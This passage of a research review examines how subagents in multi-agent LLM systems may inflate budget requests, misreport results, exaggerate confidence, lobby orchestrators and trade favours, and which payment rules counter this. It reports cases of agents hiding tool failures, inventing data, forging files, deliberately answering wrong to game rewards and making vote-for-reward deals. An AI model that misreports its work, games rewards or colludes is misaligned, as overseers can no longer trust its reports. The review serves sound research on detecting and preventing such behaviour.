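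Antle and Eppen use this trade-off to explain why firms often demand a return on investment higher than their cost of capital. A task that costs 60 and is worth 70 returns about 17%. That would normally be attractive, but a firm that funds it must also pay 60 for the cheap version of the task.

The ceiling, like the firm's promise about promotions, is hard to keep because funding a request for 60 seems to bring a gain of 10. A limit in the system's code is harder to relax than one in the orchestrator's instructions.

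Slack can also be useful. *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 2000) models a manager who can keep some of the savings and so has a reason to search harder for a good project. A strict budget ceiling removes that reason. A subagent would respond the same way only if its training rewarded it for having budget left over.

Unlike Antle and Eppen's firm, a computer system can also meter the tokens a subagent uses and take back the rest. An orchestrator could then approve 60, recover 20 whenever the task needed only 40, and gain the full 20 on average. This fails if the subagent spends the surplus on work of little value.

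### A ceiling that keeps requests honest

If subagents don't want more than they need, a ceiling can work better than in Antle and Eppen's model. In *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026) study a planner who divides a limited supply among agents that arrive one at a time. Their examples include the Covid-19 pandemic, when American auditors reported concerns that states might be requesting more medical supplies than they needed. In their model, an agent gains from each unit up to its need and loses something from each unit beyond it, perhaps because it has to store the excess.

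With a ceiling of 70, an agent that needs 50 does best by asking for exactly 50. One that needs 80 gets 70 whether it asks for 80 or 200. Unlike a percentage cut, a ceiling therefore gives neither agent a reason to exaggerate.

Salamat and colleagues judge allocations by the share of each agent's need that the planner meets. With two agents, a ceiling is the best rule that keeps requests honest if excess units do the first agent little enough harm. When high needs are at least as likely as low ones, this holds as long as an excess unit hurts that agent no more than a missing one. If excess does more harm, the planner can sometimes do better by offering only certain amounts. In simulations, failing to account for strategic requests could worsen allocations much more than limiting the planner to rules that keep requests honest, especially when supplies were neither very scarce nor plentiful.

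A subagent might fit this model if it were penalized for unused tokens or if extra context made its work worse. A subagent whose score always rises with its budget would request the maximum every time.

### Hidden failures when tools break

A subagent can also misreport after the work is done. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) provides some of the most direct evidence. The paper borrows the term "upward deception" from research on organizations, where it means subordinates hiding bad news from superiors, and applies it to an agent whose final report makes a task look more successful than it was.

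The researchers wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and gave them to 11 models. The user's requests were ordinary and didn't encourage lying, but each task had one of five types of obstacle. In the first, the tool for reading files was broken. In the second, the file opened but didn't contain the answer. In the third, the agent couldn't open the right file, but a file with a similar name contained a plausible answer. In the last two, the task was to download a document and usually to do further work with it. In one, the agent had no download tool, and in the other, the document didn't exist.

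GPT-5 judged the reports. It counted an agent as honest if the agent mentioned the problem. An agent that invented a file still counted as honest if it indicated that the contents weren't real.

| Obstacle | Hid the problem, average | Lowest and highest model | Passed off an invented file as real, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken reading tool | 63% | 28% and 98% | not measured |
| File without the answer | 76% | 55% and 90% | not measured |
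| Similar file nearby | 54% | 3% and 90% | not measured |
| No download tool | 72% | 30% and 98% | 22% |
| Document doesn't exist | about 60% | 0% and 83% | 45% |

In the third row, the agent hid the problem and used the wrong file. Some of the other cases may have been careless omissions, but the logs often show that the agent had the relevant facts. One agent searched for a drug dose, got the result "None", and then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

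GPT-5 had the zero in the last row. It often created a file there too, but always said the contents were synthetic. When the download tool was missing, however, it did not mention the problem in 73% of cases.

Guo and colleagues then varied the instructions for three of the models that had often hidden failures. Many of the original tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Removing this requirement reduced hidden failures by 23 to 40 percentage points. Removing the work that followed a download reduced them by 3 to 20 points, but didn't reduce the number of invented files.

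Direct instructions not to guess and to report any problems reduced hidden failures by 33 to 48 percentage points. These reductions are large, although Guo and colleagues call the effect of such prompts limited. But the models still hid between 25% and 50% of failures, which is far too many for an orchestrator that relies on their reports.

The agents had no rivals and nothing to gain from a good report, so the experiment measures a baseline, not an effect of competition. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents treat error messages as minor setbacks. Neither explanation requires that the agents want more resources, but a subagent that overstates its results would still win resources from an orchestrator that favours success.

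### Newer models and stronger incentives

Those models are now old, and some newer ones do much better. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task added pressure, such as an order from an authority, a threat to the agent's future use, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. A judge model compared the agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done.

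The share of misleading runs ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra had 2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had 13%. Most of the misleading reports contained false claims. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

Another task asked agents to forward a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own file under the original name, sent it, and reported success. The benchmark automatically scored the second agent higher on task completion, so training on that score would reward the forgery.

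*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of incentives using 1,532 tasks, each written in two versions. One version is neutral, and the other adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. The table gives averages for nine models.

| Kind of task | Deception in neutral version | Deception with inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting results | 10% | 51% |
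| Coding | 10% | 37% |
| Long projects with changing facts | 31% | 87% |

In the tool tasks, incentives caused the most deception in eight of the nine models. These incentives included competition for resources, rankings and other rewards, so the result is more relevant to influence seeking than Guo and colleagues' baseline. But it doesn't isolate the effect of competing for resources, and the agents weren't subagents reporting to an orchestrator.

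Claude Opus 5 deceived in 36% of the tool tasks that included an inducement, despite a perfect record in *AgentDecept*. The two benchmarks used different tasks and judges, so a low rate on one is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Obvious pressure may make a model more careful. When Xu, Yu and colleagues added three more inducements to tasks with an incentive, Opus 5's deception rate fell from 59% to 19%, and it refused much more often. An ordinary-looking incentive, such as more budget for good results, may therefore be riskier than a blatant one.

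### Checking results and use

The average rate of deception may be lower in coding because tests can expose a false claim. The evidence is mixed, since Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 deceived more often in coding than in the tool tasks. Whatever the subagent's motive, checking its report limits what a false claim can achieve. The orchestrator can rerun the tests, open the file or look for the download in the tool log. A separate program can also run these checks and return only the discrepancies, which keeps long logs out of the orchestrator's context.

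*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies very little on agents' reports about themselves. A trusted program sets each subtask's token budget from metered use in past runs and its own estimate of the first model call. It counts every token and doesn't renew the budget when the agent retries. Interrupted work can draw on a shared reserve, which the program never refills. The program decides whether a subtask is finished by checking the application itself, such as the order records, and doesn't show the agent the exact test.

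Chen and colleagues designed the system to stop outsiders from tricking agents into wasting tokens, not to stop agents from padding their own requests. The system also depends on fixed subtasks whose results a program can verify. A log can show that a research subagent ran 20 searches and found nothing, but not whether the searches were sensible.

An orchestrator can check fewer claims of success if subagents lose less by reporting failure. Suppose a subagent has failed at its task. It gains 1 point for a false claim of success that nobody checks, loses 1 point if somebody does check, and gets nothing for honestly reporting failure. The orchestrator must then check at least half of all claimed successes so that lying is no better on average than honesty. If an honest report earns 0.4 points, checking 30% is enough.

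This credit also weakens the incentive to keep trying. If success earns 1, another attempt by a subagent with a 20% chance of success is worth 0.2 on average when failure earns nothing, but only 0.12 when failure earns 0.4. If the tokens for that attempt cost more than 0.12, the subagent does better to give up. The orchestrator could give credit only when the log shows a real attempt or a genuine obstacle. A simpler step is to include "could not complete" as a valid answer in every required format. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest that formats without that option encourage agents to hide failures.

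The orchestrator can also compare requests with actual use instead of making the cut that started the spiral. If one kind of subagent regularly asks for 100 units and uses 80, the orchestrator can reduce only that kind's requests and leave honest requests alone. A subagent might respond by using all 100. The orchestrator could catch this by comparing its use with that of other subagents doing similar work, but not if they are all copies with the same habit.

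## Inflated confidence when confidence decides who is selected

An orchestrator can rerun a test that a subagent says has passed, but it can't check a stated confidence in the same way. A subagent that honestly says it is 80% sure will be wrong one time in five, so one failure doesn't show that it exaggerated.

Trusting such claims can be worse than ignoring them. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) simulates ten agents, three of which overstate their quality by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A router that always chose the highest claim got work with an average quality of 0.55. Choosing at random gave 0.68, and choosing by true quality gave 0.95. The simulation gave the three exaggerators the highest claims, so the router always picked one of them. It showed how much harm exaggeration can do, but did not measure how often models exaggerate.

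### Paying for an honest probability

A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecast is honest. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s, and the Brier score is the best known. If a subagent reports a probability *r* that its answer is right, its score is

*S* = 1 − (*r* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong.

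Suppose a subagent believes that its answer has a 55% chance of being right. If it reports 0.55, it scores 0.7975 when it is right and 0.6975 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.7525. If it reports 0.70 instead, it scores 0.91 or 0.51, for an average of 0.73. Exaggerating by 0.15 lowers its average score by 0.0225, or 0.15². In general, a report that differs from the subagent's belief by *d* lowers its average score by *d*², or by η*d*² if the developer multiplies the score by a weight η.

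If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance, a subagent would do best by reporting 0 or 1. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of an expert who thinks an event has a 49% chance of happening and therefore reports 0.

### Why a cutoff defeats the score

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the score is the subagent's only reward. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the orchestrator also selects agents based on their confidence reports.

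Suppose the orchestrator uses any answer with a reported confidence of at least 0.70, and that having its answer used is worth *b* = 0.09 to the subagent, in the same units as the score. With η = 1, the subagent that believes 0.55 pays 0.0225 to claim 0.70 and gains 0.09. More generally, exaggerating by *d* to reach the cutoff pays whenever

*b* > η*d*².

In this example, a subagent benefits from exaggerating its confidence by up to 0.30. Every subagent with a belief between 0.40 and 0.70 would therefore claim 0.70, and the orchestrator couldn't tell them apart.

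Giving the score more weight removes the gain from exaggerating for some subagents, but not all. Raising η to 4 is just enough to remove it for the subagent at 0.55. But a subagent at 0.69 needs to exaggerate by only 0.01, and removing its gain would take an η of 900. At any weight, a subagent close enough to the cutoff will still gain, because it gets the whole benefit as soon as it crosses, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny.

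The orchestrator could instead expect the exaggeration and raise the threshold for selection. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that this can select exactly the right subagents when the orchestrator wants to accept every subagent above some fixed probability. With a Brier score, the threshold should be that probability plus √(*b*/η). For example, if *b* is 0.04, η is 1, and the orchestrator wants subagents with a true confidence of at least 0.70, it sets the threshold at 0.90. A subagent at 0.70 is just willing to claim 0.90, because exaggerating by 0.20 lowers its expected score by 0.04, which equals *b*. A subagent at 0.65 would lose 0.0625, so it reports honestly and isn't selected. The orchestrator can no longer take a report of 0.90 literally, because the subagent's true confidence may be as low as 0.70.

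With a benefit of 0.09, the bar would have to be 1.00, and with a larger benefit no bar is high enough unless the score gets more weight. A fixed bar also doesn't suit subagents competing for a limited number of places, because the cutoff then depends on what their rivals report.

### What models report when a place is at stake

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models exaggerate in this situation. They used 200 web search questions, with six agents competing for two places on each. The agents ran on two sizes of Qwen3, a small open model, and on the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They fixed each agent's answer, evidence and first statement of confidence, then asked the agent for a final confidence under different payoff rules, without giving it a tool for working out which report would earn the most.

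| Payoff described to the agent | Change in confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (baseline) | 0% |
| Selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection and a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

This is stronger evidence of influence seeking than the studies of hidden failures and low budget estimates, because the same agents reported their confidence in the same answers with and without something to gain. The main limitation is that the researchers told the agents what they stood to gain. A subagent in ordinary use would have to infer that confidence gets it selected, or have learned this in training.

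The Brier score probably discouraged exaggeration more here than it would among agents that calculate well. Selection was worth 1 point and the Brier penalty could never exceed 1, so almost any agent below the cutoff would have gained by reporting confidence above it, but about half didn't. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a table of what each possible report would earn, and the share that exaggerated past the cutoff rose to 75.3%. More capable models may therefore exaggerate more under this scoring rule, since they need less help to work out that they would gain by it.

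### Cancelling the benefit of selection

The most direct solution is to take the benefit away. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, illustrates this with a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and hire a banquet hall otherwise. The mayor asks a forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. An ordinary scoring rule may not stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain. Boutilier's rule pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. He proves that every payment that keeps such an expert honest has this form.

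In the example with the cutoff, the orchestrator would deduct 0.09 from any subagent it selects. The subagent at 0.55 would then still lose the 0.0225 by claiming 0.70, and it would gain nothing.

Human experts might refuse to join such a scheme if the deduction left them worse off than staying silent would, so a firm may have to pay them more. A developer doesn't have this problem with subagents, because they can't decline to be scored.

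The weak point is that the orchestrator has to know the benefit. If it deducts 0.08 when the true benefit is 0.09, the remaining 0.01 still makes it worth exaggerating by up to 0.10. An error of one ninth in the deduction leaves a third of the original range of exaggeration. Boutilier shows that the harm is limited if the decision maker knows the benefit to within a small margin. Experts then misreport only by a limited amount, so they can change the decision only when their true belief is near the cutoff, where the options are almost equally good and choosing the wrong one does little harm.

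Boutilier also suggests making the decision partly random, so that a better option is more likely to win but not certain to. Raising a report slightly then raises the chance of selection only slightly, and a strong enough score can outweigh that gain. However, the decision maker will sometimes knowingly take the worse option.

### Charging for what the others lose

Zhou and colleagues add a pivot charge equal to the loss that one agent's presence imposes on the others. In the earlier two-subagent example, B would produce 80 without A but produces only 64 when A is honest, so the charge for an honest A is 16.

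| A claims | A's output | B's output | Charge to A | A's output minus the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (true) | 36 | 64 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 42.4 | 56.6 | 23.4 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 49.9 | 44.4 | 35.6 | 14.3 |

A gets more output by exaggerating, but the charge rises faster. The last column equals A's contribution in the earlier comparison of training rewards, so A does best when the team's total is highest.

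The calculation has to let B use the units that A would have taken. A simpler method is to delete A's work from the finished result and measure how much worse the result gets. In this example, B would still have only the units the orchestrator gave it, so A's apparent contribution would be A's entire output. Claiming 12 would raise that contribution from 36 to 49.9, so A would again gain by exaggerating. Zhou and colleagues used a reward of this simpler kind in one test, and agents that maximized it still misreported their confidence by 0.34 on average.

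A pivot charge also fails to guarantee honesty if the orchestrator's allocation is only approximately optimal for the reports it receives, as *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) points out. If the orchestrator moves only halfway from equal shares to the split that the claims imply, an honest A gets 43 units instead of the optimal 36. Since the charge makes A gain from a higher total, A would do better to claim about 4.2 instead of 6, which brings its share back to 36. This lie helps the principal, but the orchestrator can no longer take the claims at face value. Language models that allocate by judgment are rarely exactly optimal, so the full guarantee requires a program to do the allocation.

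### Audited Pivot Scoring

Zhou and colleagues combine these parts in a payment rule called Audited Pivot Scoring. It first deducts the benefit of selection, as in Boutilier's rule. It then credits a selected subagent with the value of its place if its answer is right, deducts the pivot charge, and adds a Brier score. What the subagent has left is

*xy* − *p* + η*S*,

where *x* is the value of the place (zero if the subagent isn't selected), *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the pivot charge.

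Suppose there is one place worth 1, a rival reports 0.70, and the subagent again believes 0.55. If the subagent claims just over 0.70, it takes the place. It can expect a credit of 0.55 but is charged 0.70, the rival's expected contribution. It therefore expects to lose 0.15, in addition to the 0.0225 from the score. The table compares this loss with the loss under Boutilier's rule, which Zhou and colleagues call compensated proper scoring.

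| Exaggeration needed to take the place | Loss under compensated scoring | Loss under Audited Pivot Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1725 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

Under both rules, honest reporting is a subagent's best strategy if the deduction is exact. The rules differ in how much they penalize a small exaggeration, and the difference is largest near the cutoff. If the orchestrator has underestimated the benefit by 0.01, a subagent can gain from exaggerating its confidence by up to 0.10 under compensated scoring, but by only about 0.01 under Audited Pivot Scoring.

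The Brier score is still necessary. With the pivot charge alone, the subagent in this example would do equally well with any report below 0.70, since every such report leaves the place with its rival. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could report any value from 0.01 to 0.36 without loss. This freedom doesn't affect who gets the place, but it makes the reports useless for other purposes, such as deciding whether to trust any of the answers.

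### Checking only some of the answers

The credit and the score both depend on whether an answer was right, which can take a lot of work to check. Audited Pivot Scoring therefore checks a random share of the answers and scales up the rewards to match. If the orchestrator checks 10% of them, a score that would have been 0.75 becomes 7.5 one time in ten and zero otherwise. The average is the same, so a subagent that maximizes only its average reward has the same incentive to be honest.

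The chance that the orchestrator checks an answer must not depend on the subagent's reported confidence, and the orchestrator has to check answers it didn't select as well as those it did. Otherwise, a subagent with a poor answer could avoid a bad score by reporting a confidence too low to be selected.

Rare checks make individual payments erratic. When Zhou and colleagues checked 10% of answers instead of all of them, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high in the web search task and 30 times as high in a task about diagnosing database faults. In more than half of the rounds, the audit checked none of the six agents. If the payment is a training reward, this variance is noise, and the developer needs more attempts to teach the agents the same behavior. Checking fewer answers may therefore save less than it seems to.

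### How the two rules performed

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether models follow the incentives these rules create. They gave each agent a table showing what each possible report would earn, without marking the best one, and let it choose. They counted an allocation as correct if it matched the one the agents' initially stated confidence would have produced.

| Payment rule | Average change from first confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | Right allocation |
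|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and a Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both rules removed nearly all the exaggeration. Boutilier's simpler rule produced the right allocation more often, by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5), while slightly fewer agents crossed the cutoff under Audited Pivot Scoring.

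These agents only had to find the largest number in a table. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either rule on agents without the table, so we don't know whether a model that only reads a description of the pivot charge would identify honest reporting as its best strategy. With the plain Brier score, many agents evidently didn't work out their best report on their own.

The case for Audited Pivot Scoring, the more complicated rule, comes from simulations in which a program chose each agent's report. When the program made no errors, both rules produced the right allocation every time, as the theory predicts. Random errors added to the program's calculations changed the allocation in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under Audited Pivot Scoring. When the orchestrator misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, the allocation was right about 15% of the time under compensated scoring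 and 46.5% of the time under Audited Pivot Scoring.

A developer can make compensated scoring almost as robust by giving the score about eight times as much weight, but that also makes the payments more variable. The models that chose their own reports did better with the simpler rule, so their mistakes were apparently not much like the random errors in the simulation. For now, compensated scoring looks like the better choice when the developer knows the benefit of selection precisely, and Audited Pivot Scoring when the developer has only a rough estimate, although a 46.5% success rate after a 5% error isn't reassuring in either case.

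Zhou and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that every subagent acts alone and considers only the current round, so it doesn't cover subagents that collude to lower each other's charges.

### An honest report can still be wrong

No payment rule can make a subagent's confidence more accurate than its information allows. In the web search task, the agents' first confidence reports had an average squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for an agent that always said 50%. Most of the error came from the Qwen3 models, whose errors were above 0.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an error of 0.14. Even honest reports from these agents would have given an orchestrator poor information.

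Better judgment doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate either. When the program chose the most profitable reports under selection and a Brier score, the reports for DeepSeek-V4-Pro differed from that model's beliefs by 0.67 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen3 models. Zhou and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean DeepSeek is more strategic, because the result depends on how far each agent's belief happened to be from the cutoff.

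Making the agents' confidence more accurate can even make selection worse. Zhou and colleagues had the agents revise their confidence together, which cut the average squared error from 0.41 to 0.20. But a standard measure of search quality, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.45 to 0.36. An orchestrator choosing two of six agents needs to know which ones are better, and reports that are more accurate on average can still be less useful for telling the agents apart.

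### What counts as a payment for a model

All of these rules assume that a subagent's reward affects its behavior. A firm can pay its forecasters, but it's less obvious what reward an orchestrator could offer a subagent.

The orchestrator could describe the payment in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues' agents responded strongly to points that existed only in their instructions, but other promised rewards have had less effect. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) offered money to a small model from Mistral, which described itself as more motivated but performed slightly worse. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) promised seven models outcomes they preferred, such as more lives saved, in return for better essays or translations, and reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behavior. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that honest reporting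 varies by model even where honesty is the best policy, as in some auctions. A payment that exists only in the prompt is therefore a weak basis for a guarantee.

Training reward is the more dependable incentive, because it changes a model's behaviour whether or not the model has reward as a goal. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models on a reward that combines the answer's correctness with a Brier score for the stated confidence. A developer can train subagents the same way and leave selection out of the reward, so there is no direct benefit from selection to cancel. But if the orchestrator gives confident subagents larger budgets, and larger budgets lead to more correct answers, confidence still raises the reward indirectly. The developer would have to estimate that effect to deduct it.

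A training reward also affects the answers. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, each answer was fixed before the agent reported its confidence, but a model in training can change both. If only the Brier score counts, a model can earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence of zero, while the honest subagent at 0.55 averages 0.7525. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, a subagent that didn't expect to be selected would have the same incentive.

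In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards avoid this. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and loses *k* times the squared error of its confidence (the Brier score). With a 60% chance of being right, a model that reports its confidence honestly averages 0.36 points if *k* is 1, but −0.12 if *k* is 3. In the second case it would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and report zero confidence, which earns zero. Tan and colleagues prove that this reward is safe only if *k* is at most 1, and found that models trained on unsafe rewards learned to answer some questions wrong on purpose. A developer who gives the Brier score more weight to discourage exaggeration therefore also has to raise the reward for correct answers.

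### Credit in later rounds

An orchestrator that works with the same subagents repeatedly can also reward them with future influence. Roughgarden and Schrijvers study a system that gives each expert a weight and reduces it after every round according to the expert's error. Experts who want as much weight as possible report honestly if the reduction depends on the squared error, but report a probability of 0 or 1 if it depends on the absolute error. Websites that combine opinion polls similarly weight pollsters by their past accuracy.

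Honest reporting again stops being the best strategy if only the best forecaster is rewarded. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes one forecaster who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it instead reports more than 90%, it wins if the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance. People use such strategies in real competitions. The winner of a 2017 competition to forecast college basketball games said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries and searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

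Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule without randomness can always make honesty strictly better in such a competition. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, the higher scorer's chance is a half plus half the difference between their Brier scores. If the event happens, the honest scores are 0.96 and 0.99, so the better forecaster wins only 51.5% of the time. Over many independent events, however, a version of the lottery almost always picks the best forecaster. It would therefore suit an orchestrator that gives its subagents hundreds of similar tasks better than one with a single large project.

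Many systems have no such rule and rely on reputation, on the assumption that a subagent caught exaggerating will get less work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows why this may not be enough. In its model, an agent reports high or low confidence in each of two tasks, and a user decides whether to delegate each task or do it herself. The agent earns a fee for every task it gets, whether or not it succeeds. If the user believed the agent was honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report. The agent would then lose nothing by bluffing, so it would bluff. A scoring rule avoids this problem because it penalizes a confident failure whatever the reason for it.

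Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence in 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. In a second experiment, the model answered mathematics questions and had to estimate its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points without the game and by 19 points with it. Its confidence also became less informative with the game, as the difference in average confidence between its right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

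That second change is harder to correct. The boss in Powell's model could correct for slanted evidence because it still contained the information he needed. In Arghal and colleagues' game, the model gave high reports on both easy and hard tasks, which made them harder to tell apart. Arghal and colleagues calculate that this reporting would lose the user 68% of the possible gain from delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the model reported could recover less than a third of that loss.

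## Lobbying the orchestrator

A rerun test or a scoring rule can expose a false claim, but a subagent can also lobby the orchestrator without making one. For example, a subagent whose code passes five of ten tests could list only the five passes, praise the orchestrator's plan, ask for more budget three times in different words, or back another subagent's request in return for the same favour.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates two kinds of economic model. In one, people can withhold facts but can't falsify them, as with the list of five passes. In the other, they can say anything at no cost, as with a plea that the job is unusually hard. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that language models could shift another model's opinion by choosing which facts to reveal, and that reinforcement learning made even a small model better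 at it.

Lobbying uses up resources even when it fails. If 20 subagents each send three appeals of 500 tokens, the orchestrator has to read 30,000 tokens, which stay in its context on later turns unless something clears them. The subagents also use part of their own budgets to write the appeals.

### What unverifiable talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the basic result on claims that nobody can check. Suppose a subagent needs between 0 and 100 units of a resource, with every amount equally likely, and only the subagent knows how many. The orchestrator wants to give it exactly what it needs, but the subagent wants 12 units more than that.

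If the orchestrator believed exact figures, the subagent would add 12 to its need. If the orchestrator then subtracted 12, the subagent would add 24, so exact figures can't stay credible, but a rough message can. For example, the subagent might say only whether its need is "low", meaning below 26, or "high". The orchestrator then gives the middle of that range, which is 13 for "low" and 63 for "high". A subagent that needs 10 would like 22, which is much closer to 13 than to 63, so it honestly says "low". One that needs 26 would like 38, which is halfway between the two amounts, so it does equally well with either answer.

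Crawford and Sobel show that, in equilibrium, the sender always names a range instead of an exact figure. The more the sender's interests differ from the receiver's, the fewer ranges the messages can distinguish.

| Extra units the subagent wants | Most ranges a message can distinguish | Orchestrator's typical error, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 16.2 |
| 12 | 2 | 18.8 |
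| 25 or more | 1 | 28.9 |

The typical error is the root mean square. In the last row, the message conveys no information, so the orchestrator may as well give every subagent 50. The subagent loses too, because vagueness makes its budget less accurate without making it larger on average.

Language models don't seem to behave this way without training. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the subagent's position and told each one the true number, how far above that number its assigned target was, and how it would be scored. The models mostly reported the true number plus the difference. When the difference was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own score rather than to be honest made almost no difference to their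 reports.

An orchestrator that knows the extra amount can subtract it and recover the truth. This is encouraging for systems with frozen subagents, whose habits don't change in response. But the receiver in the experiment was a statistical program that had already learned each model's habits, so vagueness would only have lowered the models' scores. The experiment doesn't show what they would do if vagueness raised their scores. Some of them could evidently be vague without being wrong, since Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range in 84–99% of messages once the researchers told it how many ranges to use.

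### How easily an allocator changes its mind

Listeners can also give a message too much weight even when they know the sender has an interest in misleading them, which *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes as credulity.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how stable a model's allocations are. Each of 20 models handed out mathematics and research questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. The researchers measured efficiency by the number of correct answers relative to the tokens used, and fairness by how evenly the allocator spread the questions. Most allocators favoured efficiency.

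The researchers then added persuasive passages to the instructions of ten of the models. Promising a reward for equal shares, or threatening a penalty for unequal ones, raised the fairness score by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Appeals to evidence or values raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most. The threat raised its fairness score from 0.49 to 0.72 and lowered its efficiency from 69 to 51.

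This shows that a few sentences can change how a model allocates resources, but it is weak evidence about lobbying. The passages were in the allocator's own instructions, which a model is supposed to follow, and they argued for equality rather than for any one recipient. The recipients never asked for anything. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to a pleading subagent in *Inter-Agent Influence*. Telling one agent to persuade another raised approvals of the first agent's flawed requests by about 18 percentage points, partly because it could try again after a refusal.

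### Private deals for a paid post

Subagents that can talk to each other can also trade favours. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the Hierarchical Game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens (points in the game) per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes, although the group as a whole gains.

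The agents elect one of themselves as manager every five rounds. The manager sees what everyone contributed and has 10 tokens for punishments and 10 for rewards. Each punishment token it spends takes 3 tokens from another agent, and each reward token gives another agent 3. The agents can send private messages throughout, and each is prompted to maximize its own earnings.

In some games the manager also earned a salary of 5 tokens per round. The table shows how often agents privately offered deals, such as a reward in exchange for a vote, when all five agents were the same model.

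| Model | Offers per 100 agent-rounds, no salary | Offers per 100 agent-rounds, with salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six models made deals when the manager received a salary, compared with two when there was no salary. When the manager instead lost 3 tokens per round, deal-making declined. This fits the contest for a budget of 40, in which a larger prize attracts more lobbying.

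However, each condition had at most five games of 20 rounds, so Grok's rate amounts to about seven messages. Seyedin and colleagues give no margins of error and hadn't compared their automatic sorting of messages with human judgment. All six models also have successors, which may behave differently.

Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals between voters and managers that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward. The voter broke 39% of them and the manager broke 33%. Still, groups managed by Claude, which made many deals, earned more than those managed by GPT-4o, which made none. All the agents in a group were the same model, so Claude's groups may have earned more because of better workers as much as better management.

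Subagents usually can't vote their orchestrator out, so they have no such votes to trade. In a system where subagents rate each other's work or vote on which answer to use, they could trade those ratings or votes.

### Loans and promises of access

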